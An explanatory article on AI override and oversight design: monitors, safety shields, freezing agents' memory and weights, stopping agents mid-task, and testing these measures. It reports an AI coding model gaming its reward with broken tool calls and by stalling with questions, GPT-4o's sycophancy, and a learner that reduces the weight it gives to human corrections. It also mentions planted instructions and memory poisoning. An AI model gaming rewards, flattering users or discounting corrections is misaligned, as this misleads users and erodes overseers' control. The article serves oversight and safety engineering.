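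The guarantee covers only the old layout and a policy that always takes its most probable action. The rover would still need its monitor for new hazards and for the random actions that a learner tries during training. The method also requires a finite list of states, but a rover's distance readings vary continuously. In deeper networks, the calculated output ranges are less precise, which makes the box smaller, and a small box may not contain any policy that performs the new task well.

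### Updating the monitor when the machine changes

A certificate for the policy is worthless if the list of unsafe actions is out of date, and a monitor can also go out of date. Stolz and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with a simulated vehicle that drives to a goal among ten round obstacles. Their monitor, a safety shield, replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It calculates the braking distance from the vehicle's mass, speed and braking force. If the braking force falls from 2 to 0.5, the stopping distance quadruples.

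Stolz and colleagues changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration one at a time and tested five trained policies for 100 trips in each setting. With the shield's old values, the vehicle collided with obstacles, mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Entering the correct values eliminated the collisions in every setting without changing the policies. Further training improved performance when the vehicle could accelerate harder but made little difference in many other settings. They think this is partly because the task was simple.

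Engineers should therefore correct the monitor first and then decide whether the policy needs retraining. In this study the shield received the exact new values, while real brakes wear out without any announcement. The record of an emergency stop can help. If Phan and colleagues' rover needed 0.25 metres to stop from top speed instead of 0.2, its brakes delivered only

$$\frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 0.25} = 1.28 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

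The takeover distance must then increase from 0.41 to 0.46 metres and the return distance from 0.81 to 0.86 metres. The system should make both changes before it hands back control, and engineers should repeat the policy's tests with the corrected monitor.

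## Language-model agents and services that learn from their users

An AI agent that edits files, sends emails or changes a company's database has no single safe action to fall back on, as a rover does with braking, so its designer has to decide what an override should do. Freezing such an agent is also harder, because it can change its later behaviour by saving a note, even if its weights stay the same.

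### The parts of a software agent

A language-model agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, the *harness*. The harness sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far. The model replies with text or with a *tool call*, which is a request to run a command, edit a file or query a database. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

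| Part | On the rover | In a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Driving network | Model with its instructions and tools |
| Proposed action | Acceleration | Tool call as the model wrote it |
| Monitor | Check of the stopping distance | Permission check, second model or person |
| Emergency controller | Full braking | Fixed program that suspends tool calls, revokes credentials or allows only reading |
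| Update | New weights, statistics or stored records | New weights, saved memories, revised instructions or newly indexed documents |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes tool permissions, channels for human takeover and hooks for rolling back actions among an agent's basic parts. According to the paper, an agent's learning can change its policy, its memory and the indexes it uses to find documents. A freeze that stops only training therefore leaves the memory and indexes open to change.

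Suspending all tool calls is the most thorough override, but it prevents the agent from cleaning up. Revoking a credential blocks only the systems that require it. A read-only mode lets the agent keep investigating a problem without changing anything.

As on the rover, the monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. A deleted file may be in a backup, but nobody can recall a sent email, so the monitor has to check an email before the agent sends it. The conversation corresponds to a recurrent policy's internal state. It can normally continue after a pause, but if an attacker has planted instructions in it, the harness should start a new one.

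### Which services change their weights

Developers adjust a chatbot's weights in large steps before a release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Telling the chatbot that it did a good job does not change them. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a deployed system should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal and its world is too complex to master in advance. The paper cites a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021, which matches drivers with riders and updates its value estimates from the results. The system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's engineers found it hard to trust an algorithm that updates itself, so they tested it extensively before the global rollout.

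Among language-model products, the code editor Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of frequent weight updates. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

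$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%. Cursor trains with a policy-gradient method, which needs data from the current version of the model. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If a filter hides some suggestions, the log should not record the 0 for showing nothing as their result, just as the rover's log should not record the result of braking as the result of the rejected acceleration.

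Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version before releasing it.

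That account dates from March 2026, and it is uncertain whether the cycle continues. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). According to Cursor, Grok 4.6, a newer model the two companies built together, learned from a wide range of prepared tasks.

Weight updates from live use are also possible outside the large companies. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes a framework that updates an agent's weights during use, without pausing the conversation. But most teams are starting with memory and revised instructions, because these are cheap, easy to inspect and reversible. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the slower adoption of weight updates to concerns about poisoned data, forgetting, privacy and rollback. In *The next big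 breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel objects that AI companies are discarding their most valuable data.

### Broken tool calls

Composer's training had the same problem as the rover's, where deleting trips made route A look safe. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never led to a negative reward.

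Suppose Composer can solve a task 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. Training does not penalize broken calls, so their share grows. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. Similarly, if the training data leave out every session that a monitor suspended, the model may learn to get difficult tasks suspended.

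Software that repairs a model's mistakes causes the opposite error. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that when researchers fed 13 deliberately malformed tool calls through four public training frameworks, most still ran because the software had corrected them. The model could then earn a reward for a malformed call. In one experiment, performance reached 74.5% and later began to collapse as format errors appeared. When the researchers also checked the model's raw output, performance held at around 80%. A log should therefore contain the original call as well as the repaired one.

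### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for young adults, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 24 hours, a group of users exploited a vulnerability and Tay posted offensive messages, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft took it offline, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. If it posted them over a full day, every ten minutes of delay in taking it offline meant more than 600 additional tweets on average.

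Taking Tay offline stopped the tweets, but whether that was enough depends on how the attack worked. Fortune (2016) reported at launch that Tay recorded its conversations to tailor its replies to individual users. Microsoft did not explain whether the offensive tweets came from this kind of learning, or which records it deleted. Repairing the flaw would have been enough if users had tricked a fixed program into repeating their words, but Microsoft would also have had to restore an earlier copy if their messages had changed Tay's stored data or weights.

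OpenAI's GPT-4o learned from its users more slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to the model in about a year, and one of them, in April 2025, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

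The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, stayed in service throughout.

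OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. This trial was not an independent check, because a model that learns to please users will also do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased.

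Freezing updates that weekend would not have helped, because the weights were not learning from each conversation. OpenAI needed to restore the earlier weights. A rollback does not change the training method, so the next update could have the same fault. OpenAI therefore started adding tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems. A rollback also leaves users' saved memories in place. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

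### Freezing an agent's memory

Anthropic's managed agents start each session with no knowledge of earlier ones unless the operator attaches a memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes this store as a folder of text files that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. The shopping company Rakuten, a customer, reports that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. No method was published for this figure, but if it is even roughly right, a long memory freeze would substantially hurt the agents' performance.

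A memory store is writable by default. Anthropic warns that an agent that reads untrusted text could save malicious content, which later sessions would treat as trusted memory. The operator can make a store read-only when a session starts, but cannot add or remove a store while the session is running. During an incident, the operator can freeze the memory by ending the session and starting another with read-only access. Archiving the store also makes it read-only, but i-SCOOP notes that nobody can undo this or attach the archived store to a new session, so archiving is a poor choice for a temporary freeze.

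Stopping one agent doesn't remove its last note from a shared store, and other agents can keep reading it. A store can hold 2,000 files of about 25,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, which is too much to check by hand. Every change creates a permanent version that records which session made it, so engineers can restore the files that the faulty session changed. They should then use the record of file reads to find other sessions that opened a bad note, because agents in those sessions may have copied it into their own notes.

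Other channels need the same treatment. If software proposes new instructions based on the agent's past work, reviewers should stop approving them until they know what went wrong. If the agent has put a false statement on a company wiki, a search index may pick it up and return it to the next session as a fact, so the operator should pause indexing of any page the agent has edited since the first warning. The operator must also stop background jobs that summarise or reorganise memories.

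### When stopping causes damage

Stopping a program halfway can leave its work in a worse state than before it began, whereas a rover stopped on a pavement is usually safe. Databases offer some protection by grouping changes into *transactions* and discarding the whole group if the agent stops before completing it. This protection doesn't extend across separate systems. If an agent has charged a customer's card but not yet recorded the order, something else has to complete the order or refund the payment.

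The agent may also have started processes that continue without it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a harness that runs separately from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. According to hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, if the sandbox fails, the harness reports an error to the model and can start a new sandbox. This is useful after a crash, but if an operator shuts down only the sandbox, the agent may try again in a new one. The operator should first stop the harness from issuing tool calls, then deal with any processes still running.

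Revoking credentials works even if the agent's code keeps running, provided the code has no copy of them. Pluto Security describes how a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credentials to each request in Anthropic's system. But the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default, so the agent could still reach any site that requires no login. The cleanup program needs its own credentials, or the override will lock it out too.

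When an override stops an agent, other agents may still be waiting for its result. If one of them treats an hour of silence as success, it will start the next step. The override should therefore send them a clear message that the work is unfinished.

### A database migration stopped halfway

Suppose an agent is copying the addresses of a shop's million customers from an old database table to a new one. It works in batches of 10,000, each in its own transaction. The shop's website already reads the new table for customers whose addresses the agent has copied, and saves every address change in both tables. A separate process is building an index for the new table. A second agent will delete the old addresses when the migration ends.

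At batch 31, the first agent begins storing postcodes as numbers, so 02139 becomes 2139. It also saves a note recommending this for future migrations. During batch 43, the monitor compares some rows with the originals and finds the error. By then the agent has completed 12 faulty batches covering 120,000 customers and written 6,000 rows of the current batch.

If the override only stops the first agent, the website will go on using the wrong postcodes, and the second agent may delete the only correct ones. The emergency program should block the deletion first because it is the only step that cannot be reversed without a backup. It should then suspend the first agent and switch the website back to the old table, which is up to date because the website has been saving changes to both tables.

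| What to do | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Stop | The second agent's deletion, the first agent's tool calls and memory writes, and the index build |
| Undo | The 6,000 rows of the open transaction, the website's use of the new table, and the 120,000 faulty rows |
| Preserve | The old table, the list of completed batches, a copy of the faulty rows, and the agent's log, instructions and model version |
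| Keep out of memory | The advice about postcodes, any claim that the migration finished, and any claim that the database rejects changes |

The emergency program blocked the agent's last tool calls, but the model received only an error message. If the agent saves a note that the database rejects changes, it will have mistaken the override for a database fault, and it will try to work around that nonexistent fault in later sessions.

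The first agent should not clean up, because it would rely on the same error about postcodes. Engineers should write and test a simple recovery program before the migration starts. If an operator only wants to pause the work for maintenance, the agent can finish its current batch and stop, leaving nothing to undo.

While the old table exists, the recovery program can rebuild any faulty row, so the system is in its recoverable region. Deleting the table should therefore require separate approval after the whole migration has passed its checks. Once an engineer has corrected the conversion, the agent can resume from batch 31, with a reviewed note in its memory that postcodes are text. If the agent also learns by reinforcement, its training data should include the failed migration and the penalty for it.

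### Keeping the freeze out of the agent's reach

An instruction such as "save no memories during an incident" is only part of the text the model receives. The model may fail to follow it, and other text in the conversation may contradict it. A setting in a file that the agent can edit is not much safer. An agent trying to repair a failed job could change the setting because it seems to be in the way, without intending to escape control.

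The block therefore has to be in software that the agent can't change. Anthropic's read-only memory meets this requirement because the file system rejects writes. The switch that stops training, the service that issues credentials and the monitor's settings need similar protection, under an account the agent can't use. The log should accept new entries but no changes to old ones, so that engineers can trust it afterwards.

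The requirement is stricter for agents that can change how they learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives task rewards and human corrections, and changes its own learning rule so that corrections count for less and less. If the weight on corrections falls from 1 to 0.1, it takes ten corrections to achieve what one did before, yet the agent may still pass every test of its current behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose testing how much a learner changes in response to a fixed set of corrections, and limiting which self-modifications it may adopt. Their evidence is a small synthetic study, so it does not show how often deployed agents develop this problem.

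Operators must still be able to make corrections during a freeze. Anthropic lets them edit memories directly through a separate interface, so they can remove a false note without giving the agent write access.

An agent can also leave information for later sessions outside its memory store. A coding agent may write comments in a program, and a support agent may add remarks to a customer's file. During the freeze, these places should be read-only too, or the agent's changes should go into a separate copy until someone has reviewed them.

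## Risks that remain, and how to test for them

An override and a freeze can both work as designed and still cause problems. If the emergency controller always takes over in time, the policy may never learn to drive safely by itself, and a frozen policy can't adapt when the brakes wear out. Most of these problems don't show up in accident figures, because the emergency controller prevents the accidents.

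### Dependence on the override

When a policy is trained with its emergency controller in place, the learning updates can credit the policy's dangerous proposals with the results of the controller's braking. The policy may therefore never learn to brake by itself, leaving it dependent on an override that could fail.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 configurations. The agents learned to balance a simulated pendulum or to dock one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. The configurations combined PPO or SAC with several kinds of override and five ways of training:

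- no override
- no override, but a penalty for each broken safety limit
- an override, with the proposed action in the record
- the same, with a penalty for each intervention
- an override, with the executed action in the record

The researchers then tested the agents with and without the override and found that some had come to rely on it. The table shows results for PPO agents whose override simulated its backup controller to determine when to step in.

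| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the same two training methods produced no dependence. Agents with identical settings also differed from one another, so the outcome was partly chance. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence and that a penalty makes it less likely. PPO agents trained on the executed action did badly on the pendulum. They needed about 28 interventions in a 200-step run, and without the override they lasted 65 steps on average.

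That study did not vary the size of the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied it in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Their filter replaced each unsafe command with a nearby safe one, and the policy received a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without |
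|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 10, removing the filter barely changed the average return but made the results vary more. Every policy still broke safety limits without the filter, although larger penalties made this rarer. A test that compares only returns would miss this remaining dependence on the filter.

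A policy's dependence on the override may be acceptable if the override is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy trained behind a valid filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends using the same filter in training and deployment. The paper's four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's line, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

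Adding the filter only after training raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding it late reduced one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Policies trained with the filter won about 77% of their games in both versions. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter had never learned to work with it and kept proposing actions it rejected.

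Even the policies trained with the filter broke a safety limit in 10 to 12% of simulated games, because a learned filter is imperfect. A dependent policy has no protection where its filter has gaps. Engineers should maintain the override as carefully as the brakes, and the vehicle should not drive without it. Dependence may show up in the logs as an override rate that stops falling while the policy keeps improving at its task, as in the plateau under AutoSafe's hard-override baseline. Penalizing interventions reduces the risk of dependence, and engineers can measure how much remains by regularly running the policy in a simulator without the override.

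### Freezes that never end

The override controller may also need to learn, for example how strongly the machine responds to a command. *Adaptive Override Control under High-Relative-Degree Nonovershooting Constraints* (Lyu, Krstic and colleagues, 2025) describes how this learning can stay off permanently. In its example, a larger command is safer, so the system executes the larger of the task controller's and override controller's commands. The override controller updates its estimate of the machine only while its own command is larger, so it never learns if its command always stays smaller.

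Suppose safety requires a command of at least 5, but a bad estimate makes the override controller output 3 while the task controller outputs 4. The system executes the larger command, 4, which is unsafe. The override controller's learning stays off because its command is smaller, so its estimate remains wrong and the system can execute another unsafe command at the next step.

In one simulation, the task controller aimed for an output of 0.5, on the unsafe side of the 1.5 safety limit. With a badly chosen starting estimate, the adaptation never switched on and the system kept carrying out the unsafe task. Lyu and colleagues solve this by learning from the machine's motion under whatever command it executes, which kept the adaptation going even from a poor starting estimate. On the rover, a small, separately checked program could estimate braking strength from every stop, whichever controller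 had braked.

A task policy can also remain frozen because of a sensible-looking rule. Suppose updates restart only after $T$ minutes without an override. If overrides come independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute, the expected wait is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1}{\lambda}.$$

With a ten-minute rule, the wait is 13 minutes if overrides come every 20 minutes on average, almost five hours if they come every two minutes, and about 15 days if they come every minute. The rule therefore keeps a policy frozen longest when the policy most needs to change.

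This risk appears in the logs as a long freeze with repeated overrides for the same cause. The designer should set a maximum duration for the freeze, after which an engineer has to retrain the policy offline, restore an older version or take the rover out of service.

### Policies and monitors that go out of date

A policy whose weights stay fixed can still become outdated if the machine or its surroundings change. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to balance a pole on a simulated cart and to choose how long to wait between commands. When the researchers reduced the mass by 30%, the share of steps with an override rose from 0.04% to 13.91%. The system stayed stable, so an operator who counted only crashes would have missed this increase.

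Training with masses that varied by up to 40% in either direction removed this sensitivity with almost no downside. But the override rate can reveal only changes that affect what the monitor measures. On a simulated quadrotor in the same study, the monitor measured tilt, so disturbances to the thrust, which affect height, triggered no overrides.

The monitor can also go out of date. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) compares a filter that adapts during use with one that stays fixed. The fixed filter led to fewer safe runs than using no filter. In a transport task, 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter, 80.2% with the adapting filter and 18.2% with the fixed one. In a gathering task, the figures were 45.5%, 63.6% and 27.3%.

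Engineers should keep using records of past stops to correct the monitor. They should also set a date to review the frozen policy, and review it sooner if its override rate rises.

### Freezes that other people can cause

Anyone who can trigger the monitor can stop the policy from acting and, if every override also freezes the learner, from learning. Under the ten-minute rule, a child who steps in front of the rover every nine minutes keeps its updates frozen all day. If each stop lasts five seconds, the rover loses about half a minute of driving per hour, so deliveries are hardly delayed and the problem may go unnoticed.

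Frequent triggers also distort the training data. If the freeze excludes every record from crowded streets, the policy learns only from quiet ones. In a software service, a user could submit text that triggers a filter, and a badly designed freeze would stop memory updates for every customer.

The rover must still brake for the child, because the danger may be real. The designer can limit the damage by freezing only what the incident affects. For example, a fleet's learner can keep training on other rovers' records after one rover's override, and an override in one user's session need not freeze a shared memory. Remote stop commands should require authentication. Forced freezes would appear in the logs as overrides clustered around one place, time or account, although a dangerous junction produces the same pattern.

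Wu and colleagues measured *exploitability*, which is how much an opponent can gain by targeting a policy's weaknesses, by matching each policy with its strongest opponent. That opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11% of games against the policy trained with the filter, and by 54 to 75% against the others. Engineers could similarly train a simulated pedestrian whose reward is the number of minutes the learner stays frozen, to see how easily someone could cause a freeze.

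### A faulty sensor shared by both controllers

Suppose the distance sensor on Phan and colleagues' rover reads 0.25 metres too far, and both the policy and the monitor rely on it. At top speed, the monitor takes over at a reading of 0.41 metres, when the obstacle is really 0.16 metres away. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 - 2 \times 1.6 \times 0.16} \approx 0.36 \text{ metres per second.}$$

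The log looks normal until the impact. Comparing the sensor with the wheels doesn't reveal the fault, because both show the rover moving 0.08 metres closer in each step. To detect it, the rover has to measure a known distance, such as the gap to a marker at its charging station. A bumper switch or a second type of distance sensor gives further protection.

A more conservative monitor doesn't solve the problem if it relies on the same measurement. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor can misjudge safety outside the conditions it was designed for, and describes a series of increasingly conservative filters. But the paper defines "more conservative" using the safety margin that the basic monitor measures. If that measurement is wrong, a larger guaranteed margin is weak evidence that the system is actually farther from danger.

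### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides begun, divided by hours with the task policy in control | It falls if the monitor misses more dangers |
| Repeat rate | Share of overrides with the same cause as an earlier one | Vague cause labels raise it, very detailed ones lower it |
| Missed dangers | Share of known dangers in which the monitor acted too late or not at all | The override log contains no silent failures |
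| Time frozen | Share of operating hours with updates off, plus the longest single freeze | Short freezes can still remove all the data from one kind of street |
| Performance after return | Success rate after hand-back, divided by the rate on similar trips without an override | Overrides happen on harder trips, so a poor match distorts it |

The override rate needs a fixed definition. Haroon and colleagues' 13.91% is a share of steps, so an override that lasts 100 steps counts 100 times, but it would count only once if they counted events. A low rate also shouldn't be a goal in itself, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, fewer interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

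*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) explains that the override rate depends on how often a policy enters states without a safety proof and how often it proposes unsafe actions there. If a rover spends 2% of its time in such states and proposes an unsafe action 1% of the time there, the monitor rejects 0.02% of all proposals. A rover that spends 0.2% of its time in such states but proposes an unsafe action 10% of the time there has the same override rate, even though its policy is ten times as likely to propose an unsafe action in those states.

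To find dangers the monitor missed, engineers need evidence from other sources, such as bumper contacts, reports from pedestrians, or a slower and more accurate analysis of recorded trips. They should analyse a random sample of trips without an override as well as the trips with one.

How well the policy performs when it regains control depends partly on how unfamiliar the robot's position is after the override. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) prepares the policy for unfamiliar positions by collecting more varied demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) changes the safety filter so that it slows the robot down without leaving the planned path. In simulation, this gave a 51% higher success rate than a filter that could push the robot off its path. The method doesn't help if the path is blocked.

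### A log with no harm

Suppose that every quarter a rover drives 1,000 hours and is overridden five times, always on busy streets. It never harms anyone.

| Quarter | Overrides | Harm | Hours on busy streets | Overrides per 1,000 busy hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 500 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 250 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The policy now needs ten times as many overrides per hour on busy streets, although the first two result columns suggest a stable system. The total stays the same only because the rover visits those streets less often. It may have learned to avoid them, or the company may have changed its routes.

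The absence of harm also reflects the combined behavior of the policy and the emergency controller. To assess the policy alone, engineers can replay the 20 takeovers in a simulator with the override disabled. If 16 end in a collision and the other four prove to be false alarms, the policy would have caused four collisions per 1,000 hours without the override.

Even for the whole system, the evidence is thin. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, 4,000 hours without harm show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below

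$$\frac{3}{4{,}000} = 0.75 \text{ per 1,000 hours.}$$

Ruling out a harm rate above one per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without harm. The emergency controller has acted only 20 times, all successfully. That record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, even assuming the 20 emergencies were typical.

The policy may also be getting worse at its task. *Guardian* (2025) describes an "illusion of safety" in which an agent with a safety shield still went a long time before its first violation while its learning broke down. Its critic overestimated the value of actions missing from its original data, and the policy deteriorated until it could no longer do the task. Operators therefore need to track completed deliveries and the critic's errors as well as harm.

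### A test plan

Engineers should begin by injecting faults, first in a simulator and then on a closed course. They can add an offset to the distance sensor, hold a reading constant, delay the monitor, halve the braking force, or block the message that freezes the learner's updates. They should write down the correct response to each fault before the test, because otherwise they may accept whatever happens. They should also test pairs of faults, since a monitor delay that is harmless with good brakes may be dangerous with weak ones.

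A common design error is to let the learner run until it receives an order to stop. If that message is blocked, the learner keeps running. It is safer to let the learner update only while it keeps receiving permission, for example once a second. A lost connection then freezes its updates, but anyone who can jam the connection can also force a freeze.

In the simulator runs with and without the override, testers should measure safety violations as well as returns. They should repeat the comparison on policies from several training runs, since chance affects whether a policy comes to depend on the override.

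To find out whether the freeze helps, engineers can make three copies of one checkpoint and give them the same emergencies:

1. The first copy stays frozen during each override and never trains on the emergency records.
2. The second copy keeps updating during the override.
3. The third copy stays frozen during the override, then trains on the same records afterwards, with the same number of updates as the second.

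All three copies should then be tested on new emergencies and ordinary trips, with and without the override. The difference between the first and third copies shows the value of the records, and the difference between the second and third shows the effect of updating immediately. Ten repetitions with different random seeds would make it easier to tell a real effect from luck.

Finally, engineers must verify that the freeze holds by comparing checksums calculated at its start and end. A checksum is a short code calculated from data, and it almost certainly changes if even one weight changes. It should cover the weights, optimiser averages, target network, input statistics, replay buffer and stored memories, but not the recurrent state, which keeps changing during the freeze. The system has to read this data from the running program, because a saved file can stay the same while the program's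 copy changes.

The test override should last at least an hour so that slow or scheduled changes have time to occur. Engineers should also feed the policy the same 1,000 recorded inputs before and after the override, with the same random seed and recurrent state, and compare its actions. This comparison can reveal a change in software that the checksum doesn't cover. As a control, they should allow one deliberate update and confirm that the checksum changes.

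### Requirements of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on stopping high-risk systems and on their learning after deployment. The Act does not class every robot or software agent as high-risk.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that only cuts the power may therefore be inadequate for a drone in flight.

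Article 15 of the Act covers systems that continue to learn after they are placed on the market or put into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. A rover that avoids busy streets, and so collects less data about them, could be an example. Freezing updates is one possible measure, though the Act does not require it. A freeze would not correct a route choice the policy has already learned.

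Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a provider that wants its policy to keep learning has a reason to document the limits on updates before release.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its requirements apply later. The original text sets 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.
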